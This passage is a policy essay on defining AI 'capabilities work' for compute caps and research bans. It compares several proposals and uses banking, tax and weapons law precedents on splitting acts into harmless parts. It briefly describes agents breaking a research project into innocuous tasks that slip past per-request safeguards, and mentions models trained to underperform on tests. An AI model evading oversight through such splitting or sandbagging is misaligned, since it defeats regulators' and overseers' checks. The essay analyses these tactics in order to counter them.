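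A rule limited to training runs also leaves the research behind them unrestricted. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could cause a burst of progress once the runs resumed. Competitors could also steal the improvements in the meantime. To slow software progress, a rule has to cover experiments, data preparation and the work of coding agents, and someone then has to decide which activities fall under it.

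### Westover and Sheffield's definition

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) starts with three requirements for a definition. Cutting the compute for capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially. This should remain true when companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid the label. Reasonable experts should also largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. This last requirement is a sensible compromise, because two engineers can easily agree that a task is data cleaning even when they disagree about whether it will improve the next model.

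The simplest definition that meets all three requirements counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would make relabelling pointless. Westover and Sheffield narrow this definition because they want companies to be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They exempt what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development, and allow companies to serve outsiders.

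They consider the boundaries too fuzzy for the definition to match reality closely. When in doubt, they would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up progress. If the definition proves hard to apply, they suggest dropping the safety exemption, the product exemption or both. Dropping both would spare inspectors most of the difficult judgements, but a company's safety team would then compete with its capabilities team for the same capped compute.

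Another proposal accepts that competition from the start. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would be a backstop against evasion. Under this scheme, a company could gain nothing by relabelling capabilities research as safety research, though it could still gain by presenting internal research as a service to customers.

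### Ignoring activities that use little compute

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible, so they are not very concerned about how the definition classifies them. This is sound accounting because if a company wrongly exempts a project that uses 0.1% of its compute, the reported total is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

Small shares can add up, however. If a company divides its research into 1,000 jobs that each use 0.02% of its compute, together they use 20%, which is more than some proposed caps allow in total. The rule works only if an "activity" includes all the work of one kind, or all the jobs that serve one project. A drafter could also limit the exemption itself, for example by letting work too small to classify use up to 1% of a company's compute in total and counting anything beyond that as capabilities work. Nobody would then have to decide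 which small jobs belong together.

A small share can also be a large amount. For a company with a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, 0.1% is 1,000 chips. At half their rated speed, over a year, they would perform

1,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about four times MIRI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1. That amount could be acceptable under a cap meant to slow the company down, because the company's main projects would use far more, but not under a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

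Work that needs a lot of compute today may also need little next year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the cost of running the tests in one index of model ability is falling about 73-fold a year. It argues that this and the trend towards smaller models make it very cheap to produce the worked reasoning that developers use to train their next models. If the cost of generating such data fell at the same rate, a job that took 1% of a fixed budget would take about 0.014% a year later, and a regulator would have to revise any threshold often.

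The rule is harder to defend when the valuable part of the research is an idea. A researcher and a model can work out a new training method in an afternoon's conversation, using almost no compute. A cap still limits the company somewhat, because testing the method and training a model with it both count toward the total. But good ideas produce more progress within the cap. If agents raise the share of experiments that succeed from one in twenty to one in ten, the same compute yields twice as many improvements, and the agents' thinking adds little to the total. Faster software is the worst case, because an engineer can sometimes test it on a few chips and then use it on all of the company's chips.

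*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty, defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance that lowers the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that improves AI capabilities. The definition applies to the advance itself and sets no minimum amount of compute, so it would also cover a method that a student worked out on paper.

Ignoring small uses of compute therefore makes sense for a compute cap, which is what Westover and Sheffield had in mind, but copying the rule into a waiting period would be a mistake. A new model could suggest how to train its successor in a ten-minute conversation that uses very little compute, and a waiting period is supposed to prevent such conversations.

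### Dean and Larsen's definition

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish what they use their compute for and that an independent auditor check the figures. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. The last item covers coding agents, so when an agent spends a day repairing training code, its inference counts as capabilities compute along with the training.

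The definition also makes task splitting harder. For each research job, a company would log which agent started it and which jobs and agents it started. An inspector could then trace a job that looks like routine maintenance on its own to the project it serves.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company with no cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% to answer customers in ways that later feed into training, for a capabilities total of 66%. Ordinary customer service takes 19%, and 4% goes to research they classify as non-capabilities work. The rest is idle or runs programs that check for misuse. In a second, slower-paced example, the capabilities total falls to 20% and customer service rises to 51%.

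Dean and Larsen differ from Westover and Sheffield mainly in classifying work by its effects. Westover and Sheffield want categories that experts can apply without agreeing on those effects. Suppose a team studying why models deceive their testers finds a change in training that prevents the deception and also makes the model better at long tasks. Dean and Larsen would count the project as capabilities work because of that improvement. For Westover and Sheffield, the classification would depend on whether the project was a narrow safety activity. They also exempt narrow product development. Dean and Larsen's example doesn't treat product development separately, so a product team's research would count as capabilities work unless it did very little to improve capabilities.

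Dean and Larsen's wording is inconsistent about how much benefit is enough. Work counts as capabilities work if it has "any" positive effect on capabilities, yet exempt research may have "minimal" effects, and exempt internal inference need only lack "significant" ones. A company would naturally cite the most permissive wording. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its exempt compute for large capabilities gains. That is a reasonable goal for the system as a whole, but an auditor must still decide whether a given project counts as capabilities work.

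Misclassification is one of the problems that worry them most, because it can happen without explicit deception. Staff who have to meet a target may drift towards the convenient label. The damage depends on how tight the cap is. If the cap allows a share c of compute for capabilities work, and a fraction m of the exempt compute is really capabilities work too, then

actual share = c + m × (1 − c)

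If capabilities work is capped at 15% of compute and a tenth of the exempt compute is mislabelled, its actual share is 15% + 8.5% = 23.5%. With a 5% cap, it is 14.5%, almost three times the limit. A stricter cap therefore needs a more reliable definition.

The 15% figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) by a year, though they are not very confident in any given detail. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a cap of zero, or of 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026. A company could not raise the 10% limit by buying more chips, because the limit is tied to past spending.

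The similarity between the two definitions is only weak evidence that experts in general would agree, because Larsen commented on drafts of Westover and Sheffield's work. All four researchers also want AI progress to slow down, whereas a company's lawyers would start from a different position.

### Safety research and the publication requirement

Much safety research also makes models more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably prevents some harmful behaviour and gives customers a better product. Developers can also use a safety test, such as one that measures whether a model can break into a server, to check whether their last change to the training worked.

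Dean and Larsen count mixed work in full against a company's compute cap, which removes the incentive to attach a safety purpose to a capabilities project. But the same rule penalizes a safety team whose findings are useful in practice, because its experiments use up capped compute. Researchers might turn to questions that have no bearing on how well models work, and these may not be the important ones. Westover would allow safety work that does not improve capabilities "too much", a rule that restricts safety teams less but is easier to exploit.

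The AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid judging the purpose of research. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. It would also have to publish the results and, by default, all the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the work was public. The group would start with a minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rule seemed to produce safety progress without much capabilities progress.

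Publication could make the safety research less useful. A company will not want its researchers to use its best training methods if they must publish the code, so they may have to study an older or simpler model. That is a serious loss if they want to know whether the newest method makes models deceptive. The AI Futures Project would approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress still became public. They would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, but only for projects that need to keep secrets from competitors.

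The proposal also has a drawback for anyone who wants the whole field to slow down. If safety compute does produce a better training method, every developer can read about it, including those in countries outside the agreement. The deterrent is also weak when only the company with the most chips can use the method. The proposal would also conflict with Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, which forbids governments to assist the publication of Banned Research. A country that adopted both would need an exception for such results.

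The AI Futures Project considers another option competitive with this one. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by applying any capabilities insights to its frontier models. The required minimum would depend on that estimate. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would have to forecast the value of technical findings, and Westover and Sheffield expect experts to disagree about that.

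### Product development

An exemption for product development is easy to justify for a new phone app screen or a tool that reads invoices, but much harder to justify for a coding agent. A company that trains its agent to find faults in customers' software also gets a better agent for its own research, and it may use the same model for both. If the exemption covered this training, a company could do much of its capabilities research as product development.

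The definition of "narrow" has to exclude such cases. One possible test is whether the improvement helps with tasks outside the product's field. Teaching a model the layout of a particular country's tax forms would probably count as narrow, but teaching it to plan a long piece of work would not, even if a tax adviser had asked for it. Relabelling the project would not change the result, because the test depends on what the model learned. However, the test would also exclude many improvements that customers want and pay for.

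A drafter could also exempt building products around existing models but count all training of general models as capabilities work, whatever product it is for. This line is clearer, but like MIRI's definition of methods, it would not cover agent tools.

### Serving outside customers

Rules that encourage companies to serve outside customers assume that the compute used for those customers doesn't contribute to the companies' own research, but it can. An outside firm might pay to use a company's model, have it write a million solutions to programming problems, run tests to find the correct ones and sell those to the company as training data. The company would record the million solutions as answers to a customer. Only the final training would count as research, although generating the solutions may have taken much of the computing.

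The firm could also supply the attempts used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a training program adjusts the model's weights according to how each attempt is graded. Or the company could train on its own records of customers' conversations, without the firm.

A customer can send a company research results as well as data. An outside laboratory could use the company's model to design and run experiments on training methods, then send the company a report. Lifland discusses this when considering waiting periods, during which the public may already be using the new model. An auditor would have to check that models sold to the public were not doing research that then reached the company. Lifland adds that a company might use a competitor's public model for its own research, so checking how it uses its own models is not enough.

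The AI Futures Project tentatively proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or on other data they keep from serving customers. This deals with the simplest version of the problem, but "buy" is too narrow, since a customer could give the data away or exchange it for a discount. It would be better to forbid acquiring such data by any means, and to apply the rule to the company's affiliates too. Research results are harder to deal with, because a ban on acquiring any software or advice that AI helped to produce would cover most of what a company buys from other software firms. A more workable rule might forbid a company to commission capabilities research from outsiders, or count the outsiders' compute as the company's own when it does. This rule would not cover findings that an independent laboratory publishes for everyone.

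Dean and Larsen would let a company train on the output of customer inference, but would count that inference against its capabilities compute allowance, even if the company paraphrases the output first. The rule needs to specify how much of the inference counts. If only one solution in fifty passes the company's tests, and the company counts only the compute behind the solutions it trains on, it reports about 2% of the compute it used to find them. The definition should also count the failed attempts, because they were part of the search for the good ones.

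Neither approach stops companies from preparing in advance. The AI Futures Project points out that even if companies had to use all their compute for outside customers, they could generate training data before the rule took effect and save it for later. People could also keep making inference more efficient in the meantime. A drafter could forbid companies from using stockpiled data, but they would need reliable records of when they made each dataset.

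### The cost of a broad definition

IFP would start with a narrow definition. It wants policymakers to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds after careful analysis, and move resources away from those activities only once a threshold is crossed. The resources could go to safety research, wider use of existing models, or applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. Under a broad definition, work on a successor to AlphaFold might use up a company's allowance just because nobody could show that it had no value for general models.

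This is a good argument against counting everything, but the narrow approach requires evidence that hardly exists. IFP itself says that researchers haven't studied the automation of AI research or its risks enough. A list of activities known to be dangerous would be short at first, and a company could describe most of its work as something else.

The harm done by a false positive depends on the kind of rule. If a harmless project is counted as capabilities work under a cap, it uses up part of the company's allowance but can still go ahead, whereas under a ban with prison terms it could become a crime. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives is therefore much easier to defend for a cap, and a legislature that copied their categories into a criminal law would need to narrow them. The draft treaty that covers algorithmic improvements of any size shows how broad a definition can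 be. It defines artificial intelligence to include any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, which would include an ordinary spam filter.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that compute limits are enough on their own. He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they seem fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and with limits on the speed of progress. A speed limit avoids the need to define capabilities work, but it requires a reliable measure of capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might train their models to underperform on the tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this. Leicht also warns that alarmed politicians with no workable definition will choose a blunter measure, such as shutting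 down a laboratory or sending all compute to outside customers.

MIRI has not settled the details of Article VIII, the research ban in its draft treaty. When a reader asked how the treaty could define the forbidden category, one of the drafters replied that they had no good answers yet. One of the reader's ideas was to ban any system that still works well after other researchers copy it into a different field. An inspector could run that test, and a company couldn't avoid the ban by arguing about definitions. But the ban would also cover many ordinary statistical methods, and inspectors could run the test only after somebody had built the system.

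MIRI's proposal contains one safeguard that depends less on labels. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, and would treat any new method as evidence of restricted research. Calling the method safety research would not help the company, because inspectors would only check whether it was approved. A researcher with a harmless new method would also need approval before trying it at that scale.

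## Splitting research into permitted tasks: precedents from banking, tax and weapons law

Even a good definition of capabilities work doesn't settle whether an inspector should apply it to a single job, a project or a company's computing for a whole year. Task splitting is a new problem in AI law, but banking, tax and weapons law have dealt with it before. People have long divided forbidden or costly acts into parts that look harmless, and American judges were ruling on the practice by 1873.

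### One project in eight tasks

Suppose a law forbids AI agents from researching better ways to train AI models but lets them process data, maintain software and run tests. A company's engineers suspect that a model would learn faster if it saw difficult practice problems more often than easy ones. To find out, someone has to measure the problems' difficulty, change the program that selects them, try it on small models and compare the results with the usual method. The table divides this work into eight jobs for coding agents.

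| Task | Ordinary description | Use to the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove duplicates from a set of practice problems | Data cleaning | Keeps repeated problems from distorting the comparison |
| 2. Record the model's error on each problem | Monitoring | Provides the measure of difficulty |
| 3. Let the program that selects problems accept a list of weights | Software maintenance | Makes it possible to show hard problems more often |
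| 4. Write a test that the program follows the weights | Quality control | Rules out a bug as the cause of the results |
| 5. Train a small model with six different sets of weights | Comparing settings | Runs the experiment |
| 6. Find out why two of the runs stopped | Fault repair | Completes the experiment |
| 7. Summarize the logs in a table | Reporting | Shows which weights worked best |
| 8. Change the default weights for future runs | Configuration | Puts the new method into use |

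An inspector who looked at only one of these tasks would probably approve it. Task 5 comes closest to banned research because it is a training experiment, but engineers also compare settings when they adapt a small model to sort invoices. Only the plan that joins the eight tasks is research into a better training method. Safeguards that judge one request at a time have the same limitation.

Engineers often split work up like this because small jobs are easier to check and to restart after a fault, so an inspector can't infer from the splitting alone that a company wanted to hide something.

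### Who holds the plan

If a human researcher came up with the plan and wrote the list of tasks, her notes and messages would show what the tasks were for, and prosecutors are used to such evidence.

The plan linking the tasks may also exist only in an agent's files. A manager might ask a lead agent to make training more efficient, and the agent might then write a list of tasks and assign them to other agents. An inspector could read the list if the company kept it. But courts usually establish a company's purpose from what its employees knew and wanted, and they have no settled way to infer purpose from a plan that no employee has read. The manager's request is evidence of a purpose, though a vague one.

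In other cases there is no plan. A company's agents might continually look for weak points in its training software, make small changes and keep those that raise test scores. In March, one agent adds error records because faults are hard to trace. In May, another adds weights because a customer wants more problems about accounting. In July, a third tries several sets of weights and keeps the best. The company now has the new training method, although no person or agent set out to find it. A ban that required proof of a plan would not cover this case, even though the result is the same.

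### Cash deposits and the offence of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $18,000 could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. The law deals with this in two ways.

One approach is to add transactions together automatically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one, whatever the customer's motive, if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash paid in and cash taken out are totaled separately, and all the bank's domestic branches count as one bank.

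The other is a criminal offence called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to break up a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report, or to help someone else do so. The deposits don't have to fall within a set period, so the offence can cover deposits on different days, which the daily total misses. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

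Intent has been the hard part, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000. When he arrived with $100,000 in cash, the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. He then went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each, and a jury convicted him of structuring.

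The Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority took this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was a crime. Proving that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them wasn't enough. The majority thought people might split deposits for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to lower the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. The dissenting judges replied that anyone guilty of structuring knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has had fair warning.

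Congress sided with the dissenters within nine months and removed the wilfulness requirement. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant split the transaction, knew of the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases before Congress acted, because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. People already convicted also began to challenge their convictions. A statute on AI research that punished only wilful evasion could cause the same problem. An engineer who split a project to keep it off a register could admit knowing about the register but deny knowing that splitting the project was illegal.

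Automatic addition and a separate offence would together suit AI research well. A regulator could add up all of a developer's training runs over a fixed period without asking why there were so many, and the law could forbid spacing them out to stay below the limit. The Sanders–Casar bill already penalizes attempts to circumvent its bans. The period would have to be much longer than a day, because a research project takes weeks or months, but a longer period would also include more unrelated work.

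A regulator would also have to decide whose runs to add together, for example whether to count those of an AI company's subsidiaries and contractors with its own. Banks face a similar question when a customer owns several companies. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects the reports, ruled on the case of a man who owned three incorporated businesses and used money from one to pay the expenses of the others. It then had to issue further guidance on other businesses that share an owner.

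An older banking case is relevant to projects that nobody planned. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly presented several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports. A federal appeals court upheld its conviction and approved an instruction to the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not claim ignorance of a project that was obvious from its combined job records. But combined knowledge alone would not prove intent. The court still required wilfulness, although it allowed the jury to infer this from flagrant indifference to the bank's duties.

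### When a court treats several steps as one

Tax law is more tolerant of splitting. In 1862 Congress put a duty of two cents on bank cheques for $20 or more. In *United States v. Isham* (1873), the Supreme Court gave the example of a man who owes $20 and pays with two $10 cheques to avoid the duty, which it considered his right. The majority in the Ratzlaf case cited this passage and added that American taxpayers could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift, because the allowance applied to each calendar year.

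In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against a taxpayer even though each step she took followed the tax code's rules for reorganizing a business. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, dissolved it within days and received the shares herself. The Court accepted that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it found that the new company had no business purpose and that the transaction was not what Congress had meant by a reorganization.

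The two cases are more consistent than they seem. The stamp duty applied to each cheque, so two small cheques could not be treated as one large one. The law in Gregory's case applied to a type of transaction, so the judges could ask whether the steps together amounted to a transaction of that type. The lesson for anyone drafting a ban on AI research is to forbid the project as a whole, because a company that divides a project into small jobs has arguably obeyed a law that regulates each job.

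Courts developed the step transaction doctrine from Gregory's case and others. It lets them tax a series of steps as one transaction. They use three tests, which would give different results for the eight tasks.

Under the strictest test, steps are combined only if the taxpayer had a binding commitment to take the later ones when taking the first. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company passed about 57% of a new company's shares to its own shareholders in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders wanted the two transfers treated as one distribution, which would have saved them tax. The Supreme Court refused because the company had not committed in 1961 to making the second transfer. Hardly any research project would meet this test, since a team can abandon an idea whenever the results are poor.

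Under the end result test, courts combine steps that the taxpayer planned from the outset to reach a particular outcome. The test would cover the eight tasks if a researcher had written the list, and might cover them if a lead agent had written it, depending on how the court treated the agent's plan. It would not cover the version in which the changes accumulated between March and July. Researchers also don't know at the start which method will work, so the law would have to define the intended outcome broadly, as any improvement in training.

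Under the interdependence test, a step is connected to the others if it would have been pointless without them. An inspector can often judge this from the work itself, without knowing what anyone intended. The test in task 4 is useless unless someone changes the program in task 3, and nobody needs to finish the failed runs in task 6 unless the comparison matters. Cleaning the problem set in task 1, however, is worthwhile regardless of the other tasks. The inspector could connect most of the project this way, but a company could defend many of the tasks by pointing to some other use for them.

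None of the three tests has a fixed period, and courts consider timing along with the other facts. This flexibility works tolerably well in tax because the government reviews completed transactions, the taxpayer usually has to prove that the return was right, and the dispute is over money. A regulator applying the doctrine to AI research would need similar advantages, above all a duty on companies to record what each job was for.

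### Chemical weapons and catch-all export controls

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It counts all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, and the types and quantities of chemicals must be consistent with the stated purpose. A list of banned substances would be a poor basis for the treaty, because chemists could invent poisons that weren't on it and many poisons have peaceful uses.

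The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals, munitions and equipment designed for their use "together or separately", so a government can't escape the ban by keeping a shell in one building and its contents in another. It also covers ingredients used at any stage of production. Inspectors can establish a violation without measuring a total quantity, but the treaty uses totals to decide what governments must declare. For example, they must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, an industrial chemical that was used as a weapon in the First World War.

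The condition about types and quantities is the part most worth copying. A company could claim that the eight tasks were meant to make its customer service cheaper. Under a general purpose criterion for AI research, an inspector would compare this claim with the work. Six trial runs on a small model used for customer service would be consistent with it. If the company repeated the trials on larger and larger models of a kind it never sells, the claim would be hard to believe. The inspector would not have to prove a secret purpose, because the company would have to give one that fitted the facts. But checking the claim against the work would be little help with ordinary optimization, where permitted and prohibited purposes can require the same work.

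Courts can also resist broad criteria in criminal cases. The United States put the treaty's definition almost word for word into its criminal law, and prosecutors used it against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered only a minor burn on her thumb, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime. A court might interpret a broad ban on AI research just as narrowly if prosecutors first used it in a minor case, such as one against a graduate student.

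Export controls offer another way to deal with goods that are harmless on their own. Governments list products that need an export licence, and since the early 1990s the United States has also had catch-all controls for unlisted products. An ordinary pump needs a licence if the exporter knows that it is for a chemical weapons programme. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if the exporter deliberately ignored the signs. The test for each sale is where the goods are going, so officials don't have to add sales together. However, American rules that exempt low-value shipments forbid splitting an order to qualify. They also limit a year's exports of one category of product to the same recipient to 12 times the value allowed for a single order.

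A catch-all rule for AI research would judge each task by the project it served. But an agent that summarizes logs may have no information about the project, and the engineer who checks its table may not know about it either. Courts would have to consider what the company as a whole knew, as the court did in the Bank of New England case.

Under catch-all controls, American and European authorities can inform an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, even if the product is not on any list. The exporter can then no longer claim not to have known. An AI regulator could likewise notify a company that a particular series of jobs counts as a single restricted project. This would work even if nobody had planned the project, and the company could contest the decision before anyone was punished.

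### Two repaired thresholds

Two proposals sought to fix AI rules that applied a threshold to each part separately. The more detailed one concerns fine-tuning. The 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it used more than 15% of the compute originally used to train the model, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

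They derived the 15% from a statistical argument. A model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, falls slowly as training compute rises, roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15. Loss also varies by about 1% for no particular reason, so a fall of about 2% is needed to be reasonably sure that a model has improved. The necessary increase in compute is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

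or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. Most fine-tuning uses far less than this, often under 1%, so the rule would leave small developers alone. The European Union instead adds up all the compute used to improve a model before its release, including the generation of training data. Pistillo and Villalobos considered such a total impractical for the United States, because one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

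The words "in the aggregate" prevent splitting. Five rounds of fine-tuning at 4% each come to 20%, so they count. The rule would still need to measure every round against the original training, because the rounds would never add up if each produced a legally new model with its own allowance. The 15% limit can also miss fine-tuning that matters. In the three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos use as examples, developers spent less than 10% of the original compute on fine-tuning and still raised some test scores considerably. Pistillo and Villalobos propose similar fixes for other methods. For example, a new model would be covered if a developer trained it with the help of a model above the compute threshold, however little compute its own training took.

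President Trump revoked the executive order on taking office in 2025, so the fix never became law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold should only trigger closer scrutiny, and that regulators need a way to update it. It cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what used to take 16 times as many. The $10,000 threshold for cash has instead become stricter, because it has stayed the same for more than fifty years while prices rose, so banks report smaller and smaller transactions in real terms.

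The other repair concerns the 16-chip limit on unregistered clusters in MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty already counted networked chips as one cluster, but an inspector who found a single small group of chips would still have had to show that it worked with others. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit, so a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

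MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered chips and requires five times as many sites. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extends published results to sizes nobody has tried. The principle is still sound, because a lower limit on each part makes the parts easier to detect individually and inspectors have to prove less about the connections between them. But it depends on the parts being physical objects that someone can count. A comparable limit on research tasks might require a licence for every comparison of settings, which would cover a large part of ordinary engineering.

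### What could be added up in research

Dollars, tonnes and chips are easy to add because each unit is much like the next. The eight tasks have no such common unit. A compute cap adds up the compute they use, but that total is a poor measure of what the work achieved. In the example, task 5 would use nearly all the compute, while task 3, without which the new method couldn't exist, would use almost none. A regulator that ignored low-compute activities would miss most of the project.

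Dean and Larsen propose recording which agent started which job. These records would link tasks that a lead agent had assigned, but not work that accumulated from unrelated jobs over several months.

A regulator could instead measure the result. However a company divides its research, it eventually has to apply the useful findings when training a large model, as in task 8. An auditor could train the same small model with the company's current method and with its method from a year earlier, then measure the gain in efficiency. The auditor would not need to know who planned the improvement, or whether anyone did.

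This would be especially useful against many small changes. Suppose a company makes 50 changes, each of which improves efficiency by 1%. By the relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, each change lowers the model's loss by about 0.15%, far less than the random variation. Together they improve efficiency by

1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64

or 64%, and lower the loss by about 7%, which an auditor could easily detect.

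Because the comparison tests a small model, it would miss methods that show their value only at a large scale. It would also miss those that improve the tools around an agent and leave the training unchanged. Its main drawback is that an auditor would discover the research only after the company had done it. A regulator could still refuse to let the company use the new method in its next large run, but it could not make the engineers forget the method or recover it from anyone who had stolen it. The comparison would therefore suit a limit on the speed of progress better than a ban meant to keep certain knowledge from existing.

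### The cost to lawful work

Rules about totals and intent are necessarily vaguer than a rule about a single act. Critics can reasonably object that such rules deter people from lawful work and give officials too much discretion, and the history of structuring law supports these objections.

In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in structuring cases between 2012 and 2014. The auditors could tell where the money came from in 278 cases. In 252 of these (91%), they found no evidence of an illegal source or of any other illegal activity behind the structuring. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as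 shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 investigations, the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that anyone had considered it. The IRS correctly objected that structuring is illegal even when the money comes from a legal source, but this also made the law easy to misuse, because investigators could treat the splitting itself as the whole offence.

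The danger would be greater in AI research, where nearly everyone divides work into small jobs. If inspectors treated many small jobs as evidence of evasion, they would suspect every competent engineering team. Inspectors would need further evidence, such as job sizes that rise and fall with the reporting limit.

Vague duties can also produce too much information. American banks filed about 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The letter cites a 2024 finding by government auditors that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. It also says that banks file defensively, to avoid punishment. The committee's leaders want a higher reporting threshold, and a Senate bill would raise it to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).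 By September 2026 the Treasury was also considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). AI companies that had to report every job that might belong to a restricted project would probably file defensively too, and their agents could produce far more reports than any agency could read.

Congress eventually limited the seizures but kept the offence. Since 2019, the U.S. Code's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments* has let the IRS seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another crime. An owner who promptly asks for a hearing must normally get one within 30 days or get the money back. A law on AI research could include a similar safeguard by requiring prosecutors to show both that the project was itself restricted and that the company divided it to avoid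 a limit.

Much of the vagueness would matter less if intent affected only punishment. A regulator can count all of a company's runs or jobs towards a cap, whatever the reason for them, and at worst a mistake would lose the company some of its allowance. Prison terms should require proof that someone knew about the limit and divided the work to evade it.

Companies could also get rulings in advance, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for its research restrictions. A regulator could also tell people what the law prohibits. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks inform their cash customers that structuring is illegal, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. An AI regulator would find this much easier, because it would need to notify only a small number of frontier companies, not everyone with a bank account.

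## General coding agents and ordinary optimization work: experiments and company records

A request to make a program run faster can advance AI research without mentioning AI. A ban that allowed such requests would be less effective the more AI progress they could produce.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a coding agent called AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop that imitates natural selection. A language model alters some of the best programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores the new programs. AlphaEvolve keeps the best and repeats the process.

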